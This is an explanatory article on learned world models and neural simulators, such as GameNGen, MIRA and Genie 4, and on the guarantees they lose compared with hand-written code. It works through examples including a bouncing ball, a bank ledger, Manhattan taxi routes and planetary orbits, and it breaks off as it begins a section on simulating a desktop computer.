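# Learned world models and neural simulators in place of hand-written programs: lost guarantees and how to validate them

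## What a simulator is and what it means to learn one

A simulator is anything that takes the current state of a system and an action, and returns what happens next. Video games, flight trainers and robotics laboratories depend on simulators. For decades people wrote them by hand, as code with explicit rules for how gravity changes a speed, what a button does, or how much money remains after a withdrawal. A learned simulator, or neural simulator, does the same job with a neural network fitted to recordings of the system.

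Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced the term "world model" to machine learning in 1990 for neural networks that predict what an agent will observe next, so that the agent can learn from those predictions. David Ha and Schmidhuber revived the idea in 2018 with agents that learned to play inside a network's imitation of a game.

### A ball in a box

Suppose, for example, that a ball moves in a box one metre wide and one metre high, seen from the side. Its state is the full set of facts that determine what happens next, which here is four numbers: its horizontal position x, its height y, and its speeds vx and vy in those two directions. An action is whatever an outside party can do at each step. Here, a fan can blow the ball sideways, which gives it an acceleration a. A transition is one step from a state and an action to the next state.

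A hand-written simulator of the box needs eight lines, and each pass through them advances time by a hundredth of a second:

```
vx = vx + a * 0.01
vy = vy - 9.8 * 0.01
x  = x + vx * 0.01
y  = y + vy * 0.01
if y < 0:  set y = 0  and  vy = -0.8 * vy
if y > 1:  set y = 1  and  vy = -0.8 * vy
if x < 0:  set x = 0  and  vx = -0.8 * vx
if x > 1:  set x = 1  and  vx = -0.8 * vx
```

The first four lines apply the fan and gravity and move the ball. The last four put it back at any wall it has crossed and send it the other way with 80 per cent of its speed. A ball released at rest from half a metre hits the floor on the 32nd step at 3.1 metres per second, leaves at 2.5, and climbs to about 31 centimetres. Because the wall rules run at every step, the ball ends every step inside the box, whatever the fan does. This is an invariant, a property that every correct state or transition must satisfy. Other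 examples are conservation of energy and a balanced ledger.

A single photograph of the box shows where the ball is but not how fast it moves, so it captures only part of the state. The part that an agent can see is called the observation. A policy is the rule or network by which the agent chooses its actions, for example "blow right whenever the ball is in the left half". In a rollout, the simulator and the policy take turns, and each predicted state becomes the input to the next step. The horizon is the number of steps in the rollout, so three seconds in the box make a horizon of 300. This kind of test is called closed-loop because the simulator responds to the policy's own actions instead of replaying recorded ones.

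Yang (2026), in *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World*, writes the same scheme in standard notation. The next state is drawn from a transition function, s′ ~ T(s, a), and the observation is drawn from a second function of the state, o ~ E(s). These draws can be random, but the box program involves no chance, so its T always returns the same next state for a given state and action.

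Learning T instead of writing it starts with recording the ball's motion. Each recorded step gives a triple (s, a, s′) of state, action and next state, so ten minutes at a hundred steps a second gives 60,000 triples. A neural network is a long formula f with many adjustable numbers. Training adjusts those numbers to make the average squared difference between f(s, a) and the recorded s′ as small as possible, and f then replaces the eight lines. Gravity, the walls and the 80 per cent figure are not written into the network, so it can learn their effects only from the recordings. If the recordings are video, the network usually takes several past frames as input, because a single frame does not show speed.

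The bounce is the hard part to learn. A drop from half a metre gives 31 triples of free fall for each triple of impact, and at the impact the vertical velocity jumps from 3.1 metres per second downwards to 2.5 upwards between two almost identical heights. A network that fits a smooth curve through that jump predicts velocities in between, which the ball never has at those heights.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a similar example in *Learning How the World Evolves*. They trained a video network on clips of a bouncing ball that loses energy each time it hits the ground. The clips came from a hand-written simulator, which supplied the ground truth, meaning the behaviour of the real system or of a trusted reference program. The range of situations and actions that the training data cover is called the training distribution. The network's position error averaged 0.064 for starting positions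 and speeds inside that range and 0.243 for those outside it, although the laws of motion were the same. The network had fitted the bounces inside the training distribution without learning a rule that held elsewhere. A second network did much better outside the range, with an error of 0.075, compared with 0.057 inside it. Its designers supplied part of the rule by using fixed arithmetic to update position and speed, so the network learns only how the acceleration changes.

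### What learned simulators predict

A network for the box predicts four numbers. Other networks predict very different things, and the type of prediction determines what a user can read from the output and check.

Many learned simulators predict pixels. OpenAI's Sora generates video clips, and Google DeepMind's Genie models generate a scene frame by frame as a user moves through it. Anyone can watch the output, but researchers have to measure positions and speeds from the images, as Li and colleagues did to calculate the errors they reported.

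The output can also be text. Yang describes networks that read program code and predict its outcome without running it. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 400 works and applies the idea of a transition to web pages, software tools and social interaction as well as to physical objects. For a web page or software tool, the state may be the contents of a shopping basket or a file, and the action may be a click or a command.

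In science the output is usually a set of physical quantities. GraphCast, a weather model, takes hundreds of atmospheric variables, predicts their values a few hours later, and then uses its prediction as the next input. Engineers call such a network a surrogate when it approximates a slower numerical solver. Its output has units, so a user can compare it directly with instrument readings or the solver's output.

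The remaining form predicts a compressed internal state. One network turns each observation into a short list of numbers, and another predicts how the list changes. The Dreamer agents learn their policies from such predictions. A related family, the joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPA), never turns the list back into a picture, which saves a lot of computation. *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one JEPA model for robot control needs about 16 seconds to plan an action, while planning with generated pixels takes about four minutes. However, neither a person nor an ordinary program can tell what the numbers in the list stand for.

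### Why "world model" names several things

For the question of replacing programs, the most useful definition of a world model is a model that predicts how an environment changes in response to actions. It becomes a learned simulator when someone runs it in place of the environment. The term is often used much more loosely, and *World Models* (2026), a survey, finds no universally accepted definition. In reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and reward, it normally means a learned transition model and a reward predictor. Yang's own definition adds a third component, a model of which tasks occur in the real world. Other people use the term for video generators that don't accept actions as input.

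World Labs, a company that Fei-Fei Li co-founded to work on spatial intelligence, tried to bring order to this in June 2026. World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) starts from the loop of action, state and observation, and sorts systems by which piece of the loop they put out:

| Kind | Output | What it has to get right | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renderer | Observations, as pixels for human eyes | Visual fidelity | A video model, or Genie 3 |
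| Simulator | State | Geometry, physics and dynamics | A physics engine |
| Planner | Actions | What to do next, given a goal | A network that controls a robot |

The division explains why a video of physically impossible flames and a faithful computation of combustion can have the same name. A renderer can produce a flawless aerial view of a city whose buildings fall apart when someone tries to drive between them. World Labs uses "simulator" more narrowly than most people do. Genie 3 takes an action and returns the next observation, so it is a simulator in the ordinary sense, and people use such systems to train and test agents.

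The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) criticizes the scheme for sorting outputs rather than the model inside. A single network can produce pixels, states or actions depending on the query, and NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 has a separate mode for each role. World Labs itself concedes that the categories are not fundamentally separate. Ghosh's *Reduced-Order Models* (2026) objects that none of the three categories records whether a model can bound its own error or flag when it is outside its range. Ghosh's objection is more serious for anyone deciding whether to rely on a prediction, because knowing that a network outputs state tells a user where to look for errors but not how large they are.

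### Why people make the substitution

People usually build simulators because the real system is slow, expensive or dangerous to experiment on. In Yang's examples, an agent that develops machine-learning models can spend days on a single action (training one model), and an agent with access to a live user account could mishandle someone's money. A hand-written simulator would also meet that need, so people turn to learning one when writing the rules is impossible, too laborious, or leads to a program that runs too slowly.

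Sometimes nobody knows all the rules a simulator would need. Yang notes that simulated scientific processes often diverge from experiment because of complexities that no one has modelled, and a network trained on the experimental data might capture some of them. In other cases the rules are known, but building a simulator from them is laborious. Wang and colleagues point out that a traditional simulator needs new geometry, materials and physical parameters for each new scene, whereas developers can adapt one pretrained network to driving, robotic manipulation or indoor navigation.

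Speed matters most in engineering. According to Ghosh, simulating a physical plant from first principles takes hours to days per scenario, while a controller for power electronics or a rack of servers needs a result within milliseconds to seconds. A surrogate does most of the computation in advance, during training.

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* argues that the open internet, with hundreds of billions of images, videos and texts, is the only source of physical data diverse enough to train a general model. Wang and colleagues describe a network, V-JEPA 2, whose developers used more than a million hours of internet video and only 62 hours of robot recordings. Ghosh doubts that this approach carries over to industrial systems. No comparable archive exists for the air temperature in a particular data centre, and careful operators avoid the faults and overloads that a model most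 needs in its training data. The plentiful recordings mostly show ordinary conditions, so they are poorly suited to a simulator meant to test rare failures.

### What hand-written simulators do badly

The hand-written programs that learned simulators would replace also have faults. Even the box program computes the wrong speed for a ball at rest. Gravity still pulls the ball below the floor at every step, and the floor rule lifts it back and reverses its speed. The program settles on an upward speed of about 4 centimetres per second, even though the ball's height stays at zero.

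Contact causes trouble in professional software too. *Contact Models in Robotics* (2023) compares the physics engines that roboticists use and describes how each relaxes the laws of contact and friction. Some of these relaxations severely widen the reality gap, the difference between how a robot behaves in simulation and on real hardware. MuJoCo, one of the most popular engines, treats contacts as slightly soft, which makes its equations smooth and fast to solve but lets bodies overlap. In a drop test of the humanoid robot Atlas cited in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), bodies in MuJoCo overlapped by tens of millimetres, while an engine with hard contacts kept the robot above the floor. *Physical AI* (2026) warns that in simulated assembly work, a soft contact can let a part slide into a tight hole where the real part would jam. A policy in training may also learn to exploit such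 flaws, for instance contacts that stick when they should slide.

Sensors and motors add to the gap. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) lists lens distortion, the beam patterns of laser scanners, and motors that lag behind their commands. It also lists noise that varies with the situation, which the simulator treats as simple random error.

These defects are serious, and in some settings a network trained on real data will be more accurate. But an engineer can trace many of the defects to a particular choice. *Physical AI* lists four such choices: the time step, the collision shapes, the solver's tolerance and the softness of the contacts.

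### Verification and validation

MuJoCo's soft contacts also show that a program can solve its equations correctly and still get the physics wrong. *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (2021) explains that the engine reliably finds an accurate solution to its own contact equations, but those equations allow simulated objects to glide along without touching each other.

Engineers check for the two kinds of correctness separately. NASA's (2024) standard for models and simulations defines verification as determining how far a model complies with its requirements and specifications, and validation as determining how accurately it represents the real world for its intended uses.

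Suppose the box program's specification requires that the ball stay in the box and that every rebound keep 80 per cent of the impact speed. A reader can verify both from the program's last four lines. The program meets this specification but still describes a real rubber ball wrongly. *Bounce and Learn* (2019), a study built on videos of real bounces, notes that objects deform when they collide, which violates the rigid-body assumptions behind rules like these. A hard impact may return less than 80 per cent of the speed, and spin can throw the ball sideways. The program leaves out spin, as well as the friction that would slow a ball rolling along the floor.

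How much this matters depends on the use. The program predicts the time of the first impact to within about a hundredth of a second, but it would be useless for predicting where the ball finally stops. This is why NASA's definition ties validation to intended uses. The standard also defines the domain of validation as the region of inputs where the model's responses compare favourably with a referent, which is the data, theory or better model they are compared against. This region may not match a learned simulator's training distribution, because having training data for some inputs doesn't mean that anyone has compared the simulator's predictions there with a referent and found them good enough.

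We can validate a network fitted to the ball's 60,000 triples in the same way as the program. Verifying it is harder, because it contains no floor rule to inspect and its only specification is a small average error on recorded steps.

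## What a hand-written program guarantees and a learned one does not

A guarantee here means a property that follows from the program's text and holds for every input in a stated range, so nobody has to establish it by testing. A rule such as "the ball stays in the box" covers every step, whereas a small average error still allows individual steps to be badly wrong.

A bank ledger is a simple example. Suppose that account A holds 100, account B holds 50, and a customer moves 30 from A to B. A transfer must leave the total unchanged, here at 150. The code takes the two balances, a and b, and the amount m:

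```
transfer(a, b, m):
    if m < 0 or m > a:  reject
    return a - m,  b + m
```

We can tell without running the program that the total can't change, because (a − m) + (b + m) = a + b for any values of a, b and m.

Suppose a network trained on recorded transfers returns 70 and 81 when the right answer is 70 and 80. Both numbers look plausible, and the second is off by little more than one per cent. But the total is 151 instead of 150, so the network has created one unit of money, and it gives no error message. The training measure, squared error, doesn't specifically penalize a wrong total either. The pair 70 and 81 has a squared error of 1, while 69 and 81, which keeps the total at 150, has a squared error of 2 and so scores worse.

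Testing the network can support only a statistical claim about how often it fails. If 10,000 transfers drawn at random from ordinary business all balance, we can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate on such transfers is below about 3 in 10,000. At a million transfers a day, that limit still allows about 300 wrong totals daily, and it doesn't apply to unusual transfers.

### Six properties of code

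Besides rules like the fixed total, programmers rely on several other properties, the most basic being that the same input gives the same output. A program's instructions are fixed, and any random numbers it uses come from a generator that repeats its sequence when it starts from the same seed. A trained network is also a fixed formula, so in principle it repeats itself too, but many networks draw their outputs at random, and the hardware adds variation even when they don't. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. In a blog post, Willison (2025) quotes an analysis by the company Thinking Machines Lab, which found that the main cause in hosted language models is changing server load. The server processes requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects how it carries out the sums. The lab published code that lets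 engineers recover repeatability. Wang and colleagues found little evidence in the literature on learned simulators about seeds, deterministic execution or variation between repeated runs. Repeatability doesn't make an answer right, since a ledger network could return the same wrong answer, such as 81, every time.

An invariant holds throughout a program's run if it holds at the start and every piece of code preserves it. If every transfer preserves the ledger's total, the total will be unchanged after a million transfers. A traditional simulator can also check physical invariants at each step. Wang and colleagues conclude that learned simulators generally come with evidence of plausibility instead of such checks, because they reproduce patterns from their training data and don't solve equations of motion.

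State also persists in a program until something changes it. A door in a game stays open for a thousand steps because the program stores a value for the door and no instruction has overwritten it. Many learned simulators store no such value. Their information about the door is spread over recent frames or an internal memory, and Wang and colleagues list keeping track of a door opened a thousand steps ago among the remaining difficulties. Some systems add an explicit store, such as a three-dimensional record of places already visited, which takes more computation and storage. Users usually can't look up the door's state either. Of 163 implementations that Wang and colleagues audited, only 6 let a user query the state of objects or physical parameters while the simulator runs.

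A program can declare the range of inputs it accepts and reject the rest, as the transfer code does when the amount exceeds the balance. A network returns an output for any input of the right form unless someone adds a check. Given a transfer of 300 from an account holding 100, it still returns two numbers. The bouncing-ball network that Li and colleagues tested also kept producing video outside its training range, where its errors were larger.

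When the ball in the box program bounces too high, an engineer can find the number that sets the bounce, 0.8, and change it. A network's answer depends on millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and usually no single weight stands for the bounce. Developers normally respond to a fault by adding examples and training again. Researchers can sometimes trace a fault inside a network, but this takes much more work than finding one in a program with a debugger.

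Finally, programmers can check parts of a program separately and then combine them. Once they have checked the code for transfers and the code that pays interest, they can use the two together without rereading either. In a network, the same weights usually serve every case, so further training on interest payments can alter how it handles transfers. Current systems are also unstable when actions are combined over time, according to Wang and colleagues. If a user holds the left key for five seconds and then the right key for three, the second action may start from a scene that is already wrong.

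### The argument against substitution

These differences support a short argument against putting a network in a program's place:

1. Code binds every input in its range.
2. Training constrains a network only statistically.
3. Nothing downstream checks the network's output.
4. Therefore the network may break any rule without anyone noticing.

Real code, including the transfer code, has bugs, which is a problem for the first premise. If a customer moves 30 from an account to itself, both balances are 100 and the code returns 70 and 130. A program that stores these results one after the other leaves 130 in the account. The algebra holds for two separate accounts, but nobody stated that condition. Rounding can break the rule too. In the binary fractions that most computers use, 0.1 plus 0.2 gives 0.30000000000000004, which is why careful programmers keep ledgers in whole cents. A specification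 can also leave something out. Without the check for m < 0, a customer could "send" minus 30 and take money from someone else's account while the total stayed at 150.

So the premise holds only for correct code with a correctly declared range. But an engineer who finds the self-transfer bug can fix it for every account and every amount by adding one condition, while retraining a network doesn't guarantee a fix for every case.

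The second premise understates what networks can do. They often generalise well to new cases, and many uses can tolerate a low failure rate. For some networks, researchers can prove limits on the output. Developers can also build a rule in. Suppose the network predicts only the amount to move, and ordinary code subtracts it from one account and adds it to the other. The total is then right whatever the network's weights are. But this guarantee comes from the two lines of arithmetic and covers only the total, so the network could still move the wrong amount.

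The third premise is the weakest because it describes how people use networks, which a user can change. One line of code that compares the total before and after would catch the answer of 70 and 81. It would still accept 60 and 90, because a checker finds only violations of the rules someone wrote into it. The checker also needs a state it can read. Adding two balances is easy, but checking a generated video for an object that should still exist behind a wall is hard, and only 45 of the 163 implementations in Wang and colleagues' audit explicitly report sensor outputs beyond ordinary colour images. The argument is therefore strongest where the output is pixels, and where people trained a simulator because nobody could write down the rules.

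### Legal turns and the map of Manhattan

This conclusion is only about what may happen, and finding out what does happen requires a system whose rules researchers know completely. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, used the street map of Manhattan, with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They turned taxi trips into lists of directions, each giving the origin, the destination and then the turns. They then trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next turn in these lists. One model learned from 2.9 million shortest routes, another from 31 million near-shortest routes, and a third from 91 million random walks through the streets.

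All three models did very well by the usual measures. The next turn they rated most likely was nearly always legal, and 96 to 99 per cent of their complete routes between new pairs of origins and destinations were valid. The shortest-route model found the true shortest route 97 per cent of the time.

However, legal next turns are weak evidence of a correct map. Vafa and colleagues show this with a variant of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 deep, until the board is full. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, because columns are rarely full. The Myhill–Nerode theorem implies that if two states of a finite-state system are genuinely different, some sequence of moves is legal from one and illegal from the other. That sequence may be long, so a test of single moves can miss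 the difference.

Vafa and colleagues therefore tested longer sequences. Their compression test uses two routes that reach the same intersection with the same destination. Because the state is the same, the same continuations are legal after both routes, and the model should accept the same ones after each. The distinction test uses two routes that end in different states, so some continuations are legal after one route but not the other. It measures how many of these the model also accepts only after the correct route.

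One test added detours by replacing some of a model's turns with random legal ones, as road closures might. A program with a stored map would plan a new route from the new intersection.

| Training data | Compression score | Distinction score | Valid routes, no detours | 1% of turns replaced | 75% of turns replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 0% |
| Near-shortest routes | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 0% |
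| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 74% |
| The true map | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The random-walk model was far more robust than the others, probably because its training data included many more kinds of route. But it too treated half of the matching pairs differently. When Vafa and colleagues drew the map implied by its routes, it had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets. For comparison, they added random mistakes to correct routes at the model's error rate. The map implied by those routes looked much more like Manhattan, so they concluded that the model's faults went beyond occasional mistakes.

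They found a similar gap in language models. OpenAI's GPT-4 solved every seating puzzle in their test when the clues left only one possible arrangement, but it scored only 0.21 on compression. When two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it usually gave different answers about which further clues were allowed.

Better training removes part of the weakness. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained an ordinary transformer on the random walks for six passes instead of one, and it scored 0.65 on compression. They trained a second transformer to predict its next internal state from the current one and the next turn, which encourages a compact summary of the trip so far. This one scored 0.71. With 75 per cent of turns replaced, it produced valid routes 95 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent for the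 ordinary transformer. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports gains in compression and detour robustness on the harder shortest-route data, using a method that includes predicting several turns ahead. However, its detour test replaced only 1 per cent of turns.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, dispute the diagnosis. They found an accurate map inside the random-walk model. For 99.6 per cent of intersections, they could read the taxi's position from the model's internal numbers with at least 90 per cent accuracy. When they replaced the pattern for one intersection with the pattern for another, the model usually chose the right turn for the new intersection, which is good evidence that it uses the map.

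The paper attributes the illegal turns to how the model represents more than 4,500 intersections, as overlapping patterns in the same 1,600 numbers. The pattern for the true position weakens late in a trip that is still far from its destination, a situation that almost never occurred in training. The pattern for another intersection can then become stronger, and the model makes a turn that would be legal there.

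A low compression score doesn't necessarily mean that the model has lost track of the taxi's position. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes and found that the model had located the taxi correctly at the shared intersection in every one, including the 94 pairs that failed the test. The failures came from difficult routes as a whole, not from confusion between the two arrivals. When they reinforced the correct position after every move, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent, and the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69.

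This is strong evidence about the random-walk model, but it doesn't extend to the other two. In the shortest-route and near-shortest-route models, the same method could read the position reliably for only 13 and 17 per cent of intersections. The random-walk model, with its accurate map and help at every move, still made illegal turns on nearly 3 per cent of rides, whereas a program that looks up the legal turns in a correct table makes none. The new diagnosis suggests a different repair, but someone who relies on the output still has no guarantee that every turn is legal.

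### Which law of gravity did the network learn?

The same question arises for physical laws. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems to predict where the planets would go next. On new systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position.

If the network had learned Newton's mechanics, a little further training should have enabled it to apply them to related tasks. Vafa and colleagues tested this with 100 small artificial tasks whose answers depended only on the true state (the masses, relative positions and relative velocities). The network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar states.

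They also trained it further to output the gravitational force on each planet. Then they ran a symbolic regression, which searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. For five samples of solar systems, the search returned five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't include the distance. The search found the correct law every time for a comparison model that received the true state as input.

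Their experiments with the board game Othello suggest that networks instead learn about as much of the board as they need to predict legal moves, which is all their original training rewarded. When they trained a network further to reconstruct the board, it often got squares wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. Beckmann and colleagues found a similar grouping in the taxi model, where intersections with the same legal turns have similar patterns. They consider this useful because when the model mistakes one intersection for another, its next turn is often still legal.

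Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute the missing law of gravity to design choices. The 2025 network divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and began training with no information about which bins were neighbours. It never formed a precise map of space, which it would need to calculate distances. Liu and colleagues used a simplified version of the problem with plain coordinates, and added noise to the training inputs so that the network learned to recover from small errors. They then varied how many past positions it could use. With 100, its internal numbers encoded the shape of Kepler's ellipse almost perfectly and Newton's force less well, and with two, the reverse.

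The networks that fitted ellipses made better long-range predictions than the force-based ones because they were less sensitive to noise, so a developer who compared only prediction errors would have chosen them. Liu and colleagues speculate that only the force-based networks would carry over to situations unlike the training data. Because they already knew the form of Newton's law, they knew to limit the network to two past positions and to look for a force inside it. Someone who learns a simulator because the rules are unknown lacks the knowledge to do either.

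## Networks that stand in for game engines and computers

A video game is a program that, many times a second, updates its state in response to the player's keys and then draws the part of that state the player can see. In DOOM, a shooting game from 1993, the state includes the player's position, the remaining ammunition, which doors are open and which monsters are dead. An interactive video model replaces both steps with a network that predicts the next picture from earlier pictures and the player's keys. The network receives no list of doors and monsters, either in training or in use.

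### From video generator to simulator

A video generator such as Sora produces a whole clip from a written description. A game can't work this way, because the player's later key presses don't exist yet when the clip begins. Developers therefore make the network generate one frame at a time, in a loop:

1. An encoder compresses each recent frame into a much shorter list of numbers, called a latent.
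2. The main network takes the latents of the last few seconds, together with the keys that the player pressed.
3. It starts the next latent as random noise and removes the noise in several passes, guided by the past frames and keys. Researchers call this method diffusion.
4. A decoder turns the finished latent into a picture, and the player reacts to it.
5. The new latent joins the recent ones, the oldest drops out, and the loop starts again.

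To train the main network, developers add noise to the latent of a recorded frame, then adjust the weights until the network can recover the original from the noisy version, the preceding frames and the keys pressed. In use, the network has no recording to follow, so after the first few seconds every frame it receives is one it generated.

### DOOM on a neural network

Valevski, Leviathan and colleagues (2024) showed in *Diffusion Models Are Real-Time Game Engines* that this loop can run a complex game in real time. Their system, GameNGen, imitates DOOM. They wanted it to respond to human players but couldn't collect enough human play, so they trained an agent to play the game. They recorded the agent throughout its training, from random key presses to skilled play, and trained GameNGen on 70 million examples from these recordings.

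The main network began as Stable Diffusion, which generates images from written descriptions. Valevski and colleagues replaced the descriptions with the player's key presses. The encoder reduces each frame from about 246,000 colour values to 5,120 numbers, and the network receives the last 64 frames, a little over three seconds of play. Image generators often need dozens of passes to remove the noise, but this one needs only four. Each pass takes 10 milliseconds and decoding takes another 10, so the system produces 20 frames a second on one of Google's TPU chips. The network does the same amount of arithmetic for every frame, however many monsters are in the room. Valevski and colleagues consider this predictable speed and memory use an advantage over ordinary game code.

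In their first attempts, the picture degraded badly after 20 to 30 frames, even when the player stood still. The network had received only real frames during training, but in use it received its own frames, which contained small errors. They fixed this by adding random noise of varying strength to the past frames during training and telling the network how strong the noise was. The network learned to correct faulty input, and the picture then stayed stable for many minutes.

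Given 64 real frames, the network predicted the next one with a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 29.4 decibels. This corresponds to a typical error of about 9 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, similar to a heavily compressed JPEG. When the network ran on its own frames, they soon stopped matching those of the real game, mostly because small differences in movement speed added up. Frame-by-frame comparison is then a poor measure of realism, so Valevski and colleagues also asked ten people to pick out the real game from pairs of clips. The raters were right 58 per cent of the time for 1.6-second clips and 60 per cent for 3.2-second clips, where guessing would give 50. For three-second clips taken after five to ten minutes of play, they were right 50 per cent of the time.

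This is good evidence that the picture stays realistic, but much weaker evidence that the game is simulated correctly, because someone watching a three-second clip can't tell whether a door the player opened four minutes earlier is still open. The researchers could often identify the real game within a few seconds, since they knew which mistakes to look for.

The recordings also limit what the network can imitate. The agent never explored some parts of the game, and GameNGen behaves wrongly there. Valevski and colleagues trained a second network on only random key presses. Near the starting point, it did almost as well as the network trained on the agent's play, but at a medium distance its image score after three seconds was 16.5 decibels, compared with 20.2 for the other network.

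### Facts that leave the screen

GameNGen computes each frame from the last 64 frames (about three seconds of play), the last 64 actions and random noise. If two players have seen identical screens and pressed identical keys during that time, but one of them opened a door in another room a minute ago, the network must assign the same probabilities to the next frame in both games. When the players walk back to the door, the network has no information about whether it was opened.

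Many facts about the game still persist because the screen shows them or gives clues to them. The ammunition and health figures appear in every frame, so the network can copy them forward. It can infer the player's location from the view, and it can estimate from the ammunition and health figures whether the player has already cleared an area of monsters. Some of these estimates are wrong. The agent usually fired when monsters were present, so if a player keeps shooting at nothing, GameNGen may produce a monster.

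A longer window of past frames helped surprisingly little. In a shorter training run, going from 1 past frame to 64 raised the image score only from 20.9 to 22.4 decibels, and most of the gain came from adding the second frame. Few frames depend on events a minute earlier, so getting those few right barely changes an average over all frames.

Oasis, a late-2024 imitation of the building game Minecraft, had the same weakness in an obvious form. Willison (2024) noted that whenever a player looked straight up at the sky or down at the ground, the model lost the player's location and made up a new world. One patch of sky looks much like another, so once sky filled the window, nothing in it showed where the player had been.

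### Four players and a football

MIRA, released in July 2026, shows how many of these problems better training can fix. Hu, Volhejn and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Multiplayer Interactive World Models with Representation Autoencoders*. They trained it to imitate Rocket League, a game of football played with cars, on 10,000 hours of two-against-two matches between copies of a bot. The network has 5 billion weights and generates all four players' views at 20 frames a second on a single Nvidia B200 chip. It stacks the four views into one large picture and takes all four players' key presses as input, so it has to learn which player's keys move which car.

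Two design choices did the most to stop the picture from drifting. Hu and colleagues built the encoder on a network already trained to analyse images. An encoder trained from scratch reproduced single frames more sharply, but its runs drifted 1.7 times as much over five minutes. They think the pretrained network gives similar scenes similar latents, so a slightly wrong prediction still decodes to a sensible picture. They also added a different amount of noise to each frame in a training clip. After four seconds, this method scored 10.7 on a standard measure of the statistical difference between generated and real frames, compared with 32.5 for training on clean past frames.

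The realism of MIRA's frames held steady for five minutes, the longest run that Hu and colleagues measured, and they watched other runs continue for hours without collapse. Image decay is no longer much of a problem for this one game.

MIRA follows the rules of the game less reliably. The clock and score are correct for most of a match but go wrong when something changes, such as after a goal. In one run, clock readings taken a second apart were 4:54, 4:53, 4:53, 4:54 and 4:53. The usual "thirty seconds remaining" message still appears when the faulty clock reaches thirty seconds, so the message matches the displayed clock even when that clock is wrong.

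Rocket League shows a replay after each goal. MIRA's context window holds only two seconds of play, and its replays always show a made-up goal instead of the one the player just scored. Occasionally, the ball in the replay doesn't reach the net.

The window also explains why cars disappear. In a version of the model with a single player's view, a car that stayed off the screen for more than two seconds was often gone when the camera turned back. The four-player version largely avoids this because the car usually remains visible on another player's screen, but this works only for things that at least one player can see.

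Other failures come from habits in the training data. A ball left untouched for a while starts to roll towards a goal, because the bots almost never left it alone. In about forty minutes of human play, the player's car boosted roughly 80 times and jumped 30 times without a key press. Hu and colleagues describe such failures as rare and localized, which is fair for a session of 48,000 frames. The training data also contained no scene in which every car stood still, yet MIRA correctly keeps parked cars in place. It would have been hard to predict from the recordings that MIRA would learn this for cars but not for the ball.

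A simulator can also produce good images while responding poorly to the player's controls. Hu and colleagues trained a separate network to infer from the video which keys a player had pressed, and used it to measure how accurately the simulator responded to those keys. Image quality levelled off early in training, while control accuracy kept improving long afterwards. Beyond a certain point, more data improved only control accuracy. Keys that the bots seldom used, such as reverse, remained less reliable. A developer who judged the model by its images would therefore stop training too soon.

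Some newer systems try to store information that drops out of the window. *Esports World Model Dataset* (2026) lists three, MASS, WorldWeaver and Consist-World, that work with explicit state, memory or evidence shared between views. The dataset contains matches between human players in three games. For one of them, StarCraft II, it also records which parts of the live state each player had access to, so developers can train and test against something more definite than pixels.

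### Genie 4

GameNGen and MIRA each imitate one existing game, while the Genie models generate a new scene from a description or an image. The first Genie, in 2024, produced two-dimensional scenes at one frame a second. Genie 3, in 2025, produced three-dimensional scenes in real time. At its launch, The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 generates interactive 3D worlds that stay consistent* reported that sessions lasted only a few minutes, users could take only a restricted set of actions, and scenes with several independent agents were unreliable.

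Genie 4 came out in October 2026. Gangwar (2026) reported in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* that it was Google's first real-time world model to generate sound and was at first open only to selected testers. Some subscribers and developers can now use it too.

The main change is the role of Gemini, Google's family of general-purpose models. According to Google DeepMind's *Genie 4*, one of these models, Gemini Omni, keeps the simulation close to how real things look and behave. Other Gemini models interpret the user's instructions, plan events and help keep the scene coherent. In a robotics experiment, Gemini 4 Argon writes a many-step plan, and Genie 4 receives the steps as captions while it generates the video.

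This arrangement could help with memory, because a written plan can last longer than a window of frames. If the plan records that the robot has already filled the first tube, the tube doesn't have to stay in view. But the caption is only another input to the video model, so it makes a matching picture more likely without guaranteeing one.

DeepMind lists limitations for Genie 4 similar to those for Genie 3. Visual details can drift and objects can fail to persist, which users notice more in longer sessions, after several complicated edits, or when they move around the scene. Interaction between several independent agents is still a research problem. Genie 4 can't reproduce real places with perfect accuracy, its sound is sometimes wrong, and it often produces legible text only when the user's description includes that text. It supports about a minute of continuous interaction.

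That is far shorter than MIRA's runs, but MIRA only has to handle three arenas and one set of rules. An open-ended model is also harder to check. Hu and colleagues could compare the ball position MIRA predicted with the true position recorded from Rocket League's memory. No program exists for a landscape that a user has just described, so an observer can check only whether the scene is consistent with itself and with ordinary physics.

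### A desktop without an operating system

Players can tolerate many of these errors. A computer is harder to replace with a network, because its users expect files to stay where they put them and sums to be correct.

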